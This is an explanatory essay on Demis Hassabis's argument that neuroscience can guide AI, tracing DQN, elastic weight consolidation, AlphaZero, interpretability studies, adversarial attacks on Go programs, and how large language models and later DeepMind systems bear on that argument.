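# Demis Hassabis and DeepMind on neuroscience and scientific understanding as a route to general AI

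## Why did Hassabis think the brain should guide the search for general AI?

Demis Hassabis, born in London in 1976, is a British AI researcher. He was a chess prodigy, and at 17 he co-designed the video game *Theme Park* and was its lead programmer. He later studied computer science at Cambridge, ran his own games studio, and then completed a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London in 2009, with a thesis on memory for past events. He founded the company DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind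 CEO role* (2026).

DeepMind set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Its early work relied on neural networks and reinforcement learning. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are also neural networks. Developers train them first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. These models became prominent only after 2017, the year Hassabis made his fullest case for learning from the brain.

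### The argument of the 2017 paper

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argues that there are a vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine, and that probably very few of them would work. Researchers who search without guidance could take a very long time to find one that does. The human brain is a working design, and the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible, so the paper concludes that the way it works is worth studying closely.

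Hassabis and his coauthors expect two benefits from studying the brain. The first is inspiration. If neuroscientists find that a computation is critical to an ability such as memory, AI researchers have a good candidate to build into a machine. The second is validation. If engineers already have an algorithm and neuroscientists later find it in the brain, that is evidence that the algorithm belongs in a general intelligence. Validation also helps decide where to spend money. If an algorithm performs worse than its designers hoped but the brain turns out to depend on it, Hassabis and his coauthors would put more engineering effort into it, where another laboratory might give up.

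Their best example of validation is temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method. The system predicts future reward and corrects itself whenever its next prediction differs from its last, without waiting for the reward to arrive. Neuroscientists later found that certain dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern that closely resembles those corrections.

The brain shows that at least one design for general intelligence works, but not that the design easiest for engineers to reach resembles the brain. Sceptics point out that nobody studies birds to build better planes. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* fairly replies that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that aircraft designers never aimed at bird-level flight, whereas AI researchers do aim at human-level intelligence. This reply supports Hassabis's case because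 he defines AGI by human abilities. Still, a machine might not need to acquire those abilities the way a brain does, and Hassabis and colleagues do not insist that it must. They write that for an engineer, "what works is ultimately all that matters", and they treat likeness to biology only as a guide.

They also want only part of what neuroscience has to offer. The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full account of a complex biological system needs three levels:

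- The computational level covers the goal of the system, or what problem it solves.
- The algorithmic level covers the processes and representations by which it reaches that goal.
- The implementation level covers the physical machinery that carries the processes out.

For example, a schoolchild and a pocket calculator adding two numbers have the same goal but use different algorithms, since the child works in decimal columns and carries the one, while the calculator works in binary. Their implementations also differ, because the child uses neurons and the calculator uses transistors.

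Hassabis and colleagues want to borrow the brain's goals and algorithms, and regard its physical details as less relevant. In their view, engineers can take an algorithm from the brain and implement it in whatever way suits silicon. Their approach differs from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to reproduce neural circuits closely, and from neuromorphic computing, whose designers build hardware that imitates neurons.

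### Experience replay

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, describe how. The network takes in the last four frames of the game and puts out one number for each possible joystick action, an estimate of the total future reward if the player takes that action now and plays well afterwards. Usually the program picks the action with the highest number, and now and then it picks at random so as to explore. To learn, it compares its estimate for the action it took with a target:

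target = reward just received + 0.99 × highest estimate for the next state

Training then nudges the weights to bring the estimate closer to the target. The 0.99 makes rewards count for slightly less the further they are in the future.

Training a neural network this way on each frame as it arrives tends to work badly, partly because successive frames are almost identical. Worse, the network's current estimates determine which frames it gets next. If it rates moving left highest, most of the new data will come from the left of the screen. If it then rates moving right highest, the data will shift to the right, and the estimates can oscillate or diverge.

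Experience replay addresses both problems. The program stores each experience (the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed) in a memory that holds the most recent million frames. It trains on batches of 32 experiences drawn at random from that memory. Random sampling breaks up runs of similar frames and averages over much of the program's past behaviour, and each experience can contribute to many updates. DQN also stabilises training by computing its targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes only periodically.

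The team trained a separate network on each of 49 games, using the same design and settings. DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them, and on 29 it achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. It did badly at games that require long-range planning, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports a severe drop in performance with replay switched off.

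The parallel in the brain involves the hippocampus and the neocortex. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, can store a new experience after a single exposure, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus replays recent experiences during sleep and rest, and the neocortex gradually absorbs them. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017) describes the evidence from rats. As a rat runs through a maze, cells that respond to particular places fire one after another. The same sequence recurs while the rat rests, and rats do worse at the task afterwards if experimenters interfere with this replay.

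In the *Neuron* paper, Hassabis and colleagues liken DQN's memory to "a very primitive hippocampus". They add that the brain seems to replay rewarding events more often, and that DQN also performs better when its replay is selective. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), a DQN that replayed important experiences more often beat the version with random replay on 41 of 49 games.

### Elastic weight consolidation

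Replay works less well when one network has to learn many tasks in succession. Training a neural network on task B overwrites the weights it needed for task A, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Replaying data from task A prevents this, but the amount of stored data has to grow with the number of tasks. In the DeepMind paper *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, including Hassabis, looked for a method of continual learning (learning new tasks without losing old ones) that doesn't require storing this data.

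They started from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the spines on its neurons, small outgrowths that receive signals from other cells, grow larger. The enlarged spines last for months even as the mouse learns other things, and if experimenters erase only those spines, the mouse loses the skill. The brain seems to protect old knowledge by making certain connections harder to change.

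Elastic weight consolidation does something similar to the weights of a network. Training always works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. While the network learns task B, the method adds a penalty for moving away from the weights that worked for task A:

new loss = loss on task B + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (weight − old weight)²

Here λ (lambda) sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and F measures how important a weight was to task A. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. If λ = 2, moving a weight by 0.5 (0.25 when squared) adds 2.5 to the penalty when F = 10, but only 0.025 when F = 0.1. Training on task B will therefore mainly change the weights that task A hardly used.

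Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive F from probability theory, treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Once the network has learned task A, a probability distribution over the weights contains everything the data from A can contribute, and this distribution can serve as the starting point for task B. It can't be computed exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value. F is large where the curve is narrow, which means that even a small change to the weight would hurt task A. The penalty contains a square because the logarithm of a bell curve depends on the squared distance from its centre.

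They tested the method on handwritten digits, making each new task by scrambling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. A network with ordinary training forgot the earlier scrambles. When the penalty for changing a weight was equally strong for every weight, the network remembered the first task much better but could not learn the second properly. Elastic weight consolidation let it remember the first and learn the second. In a harder test, a single network played ten Atari games in a shuffled sequence, with the score for each game capped at 1, which represented human-level play. With ordinary training, the total over all ten games stayed below 1, while the agent with elastic weight consolidation learned to play several. That agent also had other help, including a separate replay memory for each game and a module that identified the game being played.

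Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit result in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, finding that the method greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly harder. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) lists the method's wider use and theoretical basis as unsettled.

### What the paper said was missing

Hassabis and colleagues thought that neuroscience would matter even more in future, because AI systems still lacked abilities that people have:

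- an intuitive grasp of the physical world, such as objects, space and number
- efficient learning, from a handful of examples
- transfer of what a system has learned in one setting to a quite different one
- imagination and planning

(They also suggested that researchers could study trained networks with the tools of neuroscience.)

Planning was the item closest to Hassabis's own research. DQN mostly chooses actions in response to what is on the screen, whereas a person can first imagine possible futures. To do this, the person uses what AI researchers call a world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will change. The 2017 paper proposed studying the hippocampus to learn how this works. In a 2007 study, Hassabis and his colleagues had asked patients with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus to imagine new experiences. The patients struggled, and described spatial fragments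 instead of a coherent scene. Hassabis concluded that remembering and imagining share a process of constructing scenes. Recordings from rats fit this idea. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus resembles the activity that later accompanies a run down one of the available paths.

Hassabis helped publish one of the exceptions to the patient evidence. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) discusses a patient who had lost half the volume of both hippocampi and had dense amnesia, yet imagined new scenes without difficulty. Some working hippocampal tissue remained, which may explain it. A later review, *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, still describes many patients with hippocampal damage who have severe trouble imagining events. The link between the hippocampus and imagination looks sound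 as neuroscience, but it did not provide an algorithm, and the 2017 paper says it was still uncertain how the hippocampus runs its model forward.

### Taken from the brain, or matched to it afterwards?

In a 2017 paper, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that theories of memory in mammals "directly inspired" experience replay. The publication record does not support this very well. Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in 1992, and according to *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021), Lin wanted to shorten the trial and error in reinforcement learning. The theory of complementary learning systems that they cite dates from 1995, three years after Lin's description.

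DeepMind's account of replay also changed over time. The first DQN paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), credited the technique to a report by Lin on robot learning and justified it purely on engineering grounds. None of its 26 references is to neuroscience, and Hassabis was not an author. He and Dharshan Kumaran, another neuroscientist, were authors of the 2015 paper, which called replay "biologically inspired" and cited the 1995 theory alongside Lin. Two years later, DeepMind called it "directly inspired".

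So the 1995 theory did not contribute to the invention of replay. Neuroscience may still have influenced DeepMind's decision to revive it, since Hassabis ran the company and knew the hippocampus well, and researchers don't cite every conversation that influences them. Hassabis and colleagues say that AI researchers often borrow from neuroscience without acknowledging it, which may be true but is hard to check. The theory also drew on work with artificial neural networks, since it was proposed partly to explain how a brain could avoid the catastrophic forgetting seen in them.

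Elastic weight consolidation has a much better claim to inspiration from neuroscience, because its paper starts with findings in mice and reasons from them to the algorithm. But those findings could suggest only that a network should protect some of its weights. A statistical approximation that David MacKay had applied to neural networks in 1992 determined which weights to protect and how firmly. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou describes this as the usual pattern, in which neuroscience can suggest what to try, but mathematics and engineering have to supply the method.

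Hassabis and colleagues come close to agreeing when they write, near the end of their paper, that neuroscience has "rarely involved a simple transfer of full-fledged solutions" and has mostly raised good questions and provided early clues about mechanisms. This claim is more modest than "directly inspired", and the evidence supports it better. Gershman (2024) goes further in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, arguing that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain but that ideas flowed mostly from AI into neuroscience.

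If Gershman is right, inspiration is the weaker half of Hassabis's case, so the case depends more on validation. In 2012, for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, the journal *Nature* asked four researchers, including Hassabis and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. In Brooks, Hassabis and colleagues (2012), *Is the brain a good model for machine intelligence?*, Hassabis already set out both inspiration and validation and complained that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain. Brooks argued that scientists had modelled computers on people and then brains on computers, and that this circle was keeping them from new ideas. His objection also applies to validation. If neuroscientists look at the brain through ideas borrowed from computing, then finding a computing algorithm there is weaker evidence than it appears. It is still some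 evidence, because the dopamine neurons could have fired in a pattern that didn't fit the algorithm.

The biologist Dennis Bray objected that a single synapse contains hundreds of different proteins and that no line of code can substitute for it. He thought copper and silicon would be enough to build ever more intelligent machines, but that reproducing a brain would require something like living cells. Hassabis can accept nearly all of this, since he never wanted to copy the brain at the implementation level.

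Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist and co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, agreed that understanding cognition at the algorithmic level would help AI enormously, but doubted that the best algorithm for a brain is also the best one for a computer. Signals in the brain travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly than signals in a modern processor, and a computer's memory is practically unlimited. A computer can therefore use brute-force search and learn from millions of examples, whereas a brain has to use its resources sparingly. If Shashua is right, Marr's levels are less separable than Hassabis needs them to be, because the best algorithm depends partly on the hardware.

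DQN fits Shashua's description rather well. It trained on about 38 days' worth of play for each game, while the professional tester it competed with had practised for about two hours. Hassabis and colleagues would see the difference as a failure to learn efficiently, which neuroscience might help to fix. Shashua would be more inclined to see it as extra practice that a computer can easily do.

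## How do AlphaGo and AlphaZero work, and how well are they understood?

DeepMind's programs for the board game Go added the planning that DQN lacked, by combining a neural network with a search through future moves. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A program can check only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Chess programs have the same problem, and for decades they dealt with it partly by using handwritten rules to judge positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, nobody found such rules that worked for Go, so a program had to learn to judge positions from games.

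### A network combined with a search

The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The first is a probability P for each move, which measures how promising the move looks before any search. The second is a value, an estimate of who is winning, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. (The first AlphaGo used a separate network for each.)

The program then runs Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible future positions, starting from the current one, through many short simulations. Each simulation has three steps:

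1. The program follows moves down the tree, picking one at each position with the selection rule below, until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position once, which gives a value and a P for each move from there.
3. The program passes the value back up the path. For every move on the path it adds one to the number of visits and updates Q, the average of all the values found beyond that move, as seen by the player making it.

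The selection rule picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to that move)

Here c is a constant that the designers set, and the total counts visits to all the moves from that position. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

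Suppose c = 1.5 and there have been 100 total visits. Move A has P = 0.6, 80 visits and Q = 0.50, so it scores 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.61. Move B has P = 0.1, 2 visits and Q = 0.55, so it scores 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10/3 = 1.05. The search explores B next, although the network gave A six times the probability. If the next three visits to B each return a value of 0.10, B's average drops to 0.28 and its score to about 0.53, and the search returns to A.

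When the simulations end, the program plays the move with the most visits. The move with the highest average value, Q, would be a less reliable choice, because an average over two visits could easily be a fluke.

### How the network learns

To build the first AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves of expert human players and improved it through self-play. It then trained a second network to predict who would win when the first played against itself. While searching for a move, AlphaGo also played some games out quickly to the end to help judge positions.

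*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which stopped using human games and quick playouts and merged the two networks into one. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Both programs start with random weights and the rules of the game.

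AlphaZero plays against itself, running a search of 800 simulations before every move. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and later the result of the game, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π × log P + a small penalty on large weights

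The first term pulls the value v towards the actual result, and the second pulls the move probabilities P towards the search's choices. If the search gave three moves 75%, 20% and 5% of its visits, and the network had given them probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the second term is about 0.97. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.69 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. If the network had put the value at 0.3 and the player went on to win, the first term adds (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49.

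This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network improves its guesses by learning to imitate the search, and better guesses then help the search find even better moves. The game results keep the process tied to real wins and losses.

AlphaZero keeps one network, updates it continually, and always generates self-play games with the latest weights, without first testing them against an earlier version. Popular accounts often describe a succession of generations, each of which has to beat the last. That describes AlphaGo Zero, where a new version took over the self-play only if it won at least 55% of its games against the best version so far.

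### How strong the programs became

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, as a University of Alberta chronology records. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and Go players still discuss it. The selection rule allows such moves because the search can keep visiting a move that looks unlikely at first if the positions after it turn out well.

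After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from self-play, was beating it within a day.

DeepMind then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and measured how much the search contributed in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. The network alone, playing whichever move had the highest P, was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With the search, it was rated 5,185. The search depends just as heavily on the network, since earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search without a comparable network were much weaker than conventional ones.

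AlphaZero's best-known result was in chess, where it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish 100 times at one minute per move, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws. The training took more computing than four hours suggests, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, and the full nine hours of chess training used 44 million games. Shashua's remark about what a computer can do with unlimited examples applies even more to AlphaZero than to DQN.

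*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that plays chess cannot play Go.

### What the design owes to neuroscience

Hassabis and colleagues mention Go several times in their 2017 paper as a success for ideas that came from studying brains and behaviour. They trace reinforcement learning to research on how animals learn, and temporal-difference methods to conditioning experiments. They also say that recordings from the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks. These networks process an image or a board in small overlapping patches, and both AlphaGo and AlphaZero use them.

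These influences are real but rather distant. AlphaZero's training, for instance, compares each predicted value with the final result of the game, not with the next prediction as temporal-difference learning does. Some of the largest gains came from engineering. In AlphaGo Zero, switching to a newer type of convolutional network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added around another 600.

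The parallel with planning is closer, since AlphaZero runs through possible futures before choosing, as people and rats seem to. But tree search comes from computer science, and programmers had used it for chess for decades. Conventional chess programs assume that each side will choose its best move, and pass the resulting evaluation up the tree, so a single bad error in judging a position can reach the top. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so a neural network's errors tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues give this statistical argument, which doesn't rely on neuroscience, as a reason why combining the search with a neural network may work.

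DeepMind describes AlphaZero's search as arguably more "human-like" than Stockfish's because it is far more selective, examining about 80,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million. Even AlphaZero's rate is still far beyond what a person could manage.

AlphaZero also leaves most of the 2017 paper's planning problem unsolved. Hassabis and colleagues wanted machines to learn a world model from experience. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the exact rules, so it can always compute the position a move will lead to. Hassabis and colleagues also noted that human planning is "jumpy", moving between distant goals and immediate steps, while AlphaZero looks ahead one move at a time. The program is therefore strong evidence for combining learning with search, at least where the rules are known, but weaker evidence for taking guidance from the brain.

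### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

People wrote AlphaZero's search and training procedure, and they understand both completely. For any move, an engineer can print out the visit counts, value estimates (Q) and prior probabilities (P) that led to it. Explaining why the network evaluated a position as it did is much harder, because the evaluation depends on millions of weights that were learned in training rather than chosen by people.

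In a short section on this problem, the 2017 paper calls the products of AI research "black boxes" and uses the term "virtual brain analytics" for studying them with the tools of neuroscience. A researcher can record from single units, as neuroscientists record from single cells, or remove units to see which abilities the network loses, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. This should be easier than studying a brain, because the researcher can observe every component and change any of them.

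Hassabis later helped carry out this kind of study on AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether a program that had never seen a human game had learned human chess concepts. They took concepts from Stockfish's evaluation function, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. A computer can calculate every one of these concepts from a position.

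They then fed AlphaZero positions from human games and recorded the activity in each layer of the network. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting the concept from a weighted sum of that activity. They kept the probes simple so that success would reflect what the network had already computed, rather than chess knowledge the probe had picked up in training. As a check, they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers. By repeating this for versions of the network saved during training, they could tell when a concept appeared and in which layer.

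The probes detected many concepts. The researchers scored the probes for numerical concepts with r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, r² was very low early in training but exceeded 0.75 in the middle layers after 64,000 of the million training steps. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network itself looks ahead a little before the search begins.

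AlphaZero learned chess concepts in a partly familiar order. Its value estimates first reflected the number and strength of the pieces, and later king safety and mobility. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a coauthor, reached much the same view by studying games between successive versions before he saw these results. He thought the version at 32,000 training steps had learned what the pieces were worth and the version at 64,000 understood king safety better. AlphaZero's openings developed quite differently from human ones. Nearly all early recorded human games begin by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players broadened their choice over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero started with every first move about equally likely and narrowed them down.

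These results show that the network contains information about a concept, but not that it uses that information. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might also be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept. They could barely detect some concepts, many of them involving pawns. Because they started from a list of human concepts, their probes could not identify an idea that no human had thought of.

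### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, again including Hassabis, looked for such ideas. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for patterns of network activity that were consistently stronger along the chosen line. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

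The researchers then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves could learn each concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They also dropped any concept that they could describe at least as well using the network's activity on human games as on AlphaZero's own games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

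| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four improved, and their comments suggest that they grasped at least some of the ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which weakened the opponent's defences enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster given this puzzle first chose a natural developing move, but later called AlphaZero's move "clever". That player's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four.

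The numbers are small, however. The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. On another concept, which involved valuing space above material, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in a new one afterwards. The study makes it plausible that people can learn new chess ideas from a network, but it explains only a small part of what AlphaZero has learned.

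### Weaknesses in a similar program

Another test of understanding is whether people can predict where a program will fail. KataGo is an open-source Go program that combines a network with search, much as AlphaZero does, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

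The attacking programs did not play Go well, but they steered KataGo into positions that it badly misjudged, where it made serious blunders. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

KataGo lost these games even though it was using search, probably because the search relies on the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches. Averaging these evaluations helps when some are too high and others too low, but not when the network makes the same mistake throughout a branch of the tree. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, not AlphaZero, so AlphaZero may not have exactly the same fault, but nothing in its design rules out a similar one.

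The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. All three defended programs remained vulnerable to attacks of the same general type. Go should be a favourable case for repair, because these programs are far stronger than human players and can, in principle, become harder to exploit without playing worse in ordinary games.

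## Did large language models show that the brain was not needed?

Hassabis has said that language was easier for machines than he had expected. In a spring 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, which Versolexis transcribed, he said that he and others had thought machines might need one to three more breakthroughs to handle language, concepts and abstractions. Transformers, which Google researchers invented in 2017, and some reinforcement learning were enough. In a conversation at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), he called the success of transformers with language "probably the only surprise" of the past 15 years on the scientific side.

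Hassabis was surprised that a system could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in a real or simulated world. DeepMind's game-playing programs had all learned by acting. He suggested that language models get some of the missing contact with reality from human testers, who know the world and pass on a little of that knowledge when they approve or reject a model's answers. This can only be part of the explanation, because OpenAI's GPT-3 could already translate and answer questions in 2020, before anyone had trained it on human ratings.

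### What a transformer takes from the brain

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, mixes information between tokens. For each token the network computes three more lists, called a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, number by number, and adding up the results. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values:

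output for a token = sum over tokens of softmax(query · key / √d) × value

Here d is the length of the lists, and softmax means raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the scaled scores for "it" in "The dog dropped the ball because it was tired" are 2 for "dog" and 0 for "ball", then, ignoring the other words, the attention weights are e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, for "dog" and about 0.12 for "ball". The new representation of "it" therefore draws mostly on "dog". Training produces this behavior without a hand-written rule about pronouns, by adjusting the network weights that produce the queries, keys and values to improve prediction of the next token.

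The transformer is only distantly indebted to neuroscience, though defenders of the neuroscience route can point out that it is a neural network and that Hassabis and colleagues had listed attention in 2017 among the ideas AI shares with the study of the brain. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) justified the transformer on engineering grounds, mainly that it can process all the words of a training sentence at once, while earlier networks had to read them in order. Its attention also works differently from human attention, which picks out a few things because the brain can't process everything. A standard transformer compares each token with every token before it.

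### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument against borrowing from human minds in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. In his account, researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but as computing gets cheaper, simpler methods that can use more of it overtake those programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

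Large language models look like another example, and they are a serious challenge to the 2017 paper. In it, Hassabis and colleagues argued that researchers needed guidance because very few of the possible designs for an intelligent machine would work. Developers then took one fairly simple design, trained it to predict text, and made it larger. It learned to translate, write programs and do mathematics, although nobody had worked out how the brain does any of these. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These systems do not appear to depend on any neuroscience discovery made since 2017.

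Sutton's essay does not quite rule out Hassabis's proposal, however. Sutton warns against building in knowledge about a particular subject, and recommends search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. Hassabis wanted to take general learning algorithms from the brain. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, closely fits Sutton's advice. The essay weakens the practical side of Hassabis's argument more, because researchers can enlarge a system that already works instead of looking for an algorithm in the brain.

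Sutton himself thinks that language models are a dead end, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* reports. According to The Decoder, he objects that their knowledge enters at design time and that they can't keep learning from experience. His own proposal, in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), calls for continual learning, world models and planning. Hassabis wants these too, although the two disagree about where to look for ideas. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed are aiming for a system with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

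### The NeuroAI reply

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador and colleagues make a different case for neuroscience. They argue that language and board games are recent or specifically human skills, while the abilities all animals share, such as moving about and coping with unfamiliar surroundings, evolved over more than 500 million years. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match its living counterpart. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

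The gap they describe is real, and success with text doesn't close it. But if machines can't yet match an ability, that is weak evidence that engineers need to study the brain to do so. The same reasoning would have applied to language in 2017. DeepMind is also trying another approach. In Y Combinator's April 2026 interview, *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis says he expects robots to run on models trained on text, images, sound and video, such as Google's Gemini. If those robots come to move as well as animals do, the NeuroAI argument will be much weaker.

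### How search and learning returned

Hassabis has had more success with his other bet, on combining learning with search. In the same interview he says that aspects of AlphaGo are coming back in the "thinking" modes of current models, which write out intermediate reasoning before answering. The resemblance is loose, because a model can reason at length without building a tree of positions as AlphaGo did. The connection is more direct in two DeepMind systems.

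*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's training to mathematics. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The statements still to be proved correspond to a board position, and a proof step that Lean accepts corresponds to a move. A language model suggests steps and estimates how promising the position is, and a tree search explores those steps. When the search finds a complete proof, training makes the model more likely to choose the steps in it. Few problems existed in Lean, so another language model translated ordinary mathematical problems into Lean, producing millions of practice problems. Before answering the hardest questions, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each one.

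At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing DeepMind's total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours. A year later, a version of Gemini working in ordinary language solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. This general language model did better than the more specialised design, much as Sutton would have predicted.

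AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs using a method inspired by biological evolution rather than the brain. A person supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores the results (Novikov et al., 2025). Gemini proposes changes, the scoring program tests each new version, and the system keeps the good ones as material for further proposals.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. A 4-by-4 matrix is also a 2-by-2 grid of smaller matrices, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Saving one more multiplication is a small gain, but it compounds when a program applies the method repeatedly to larger matrices.

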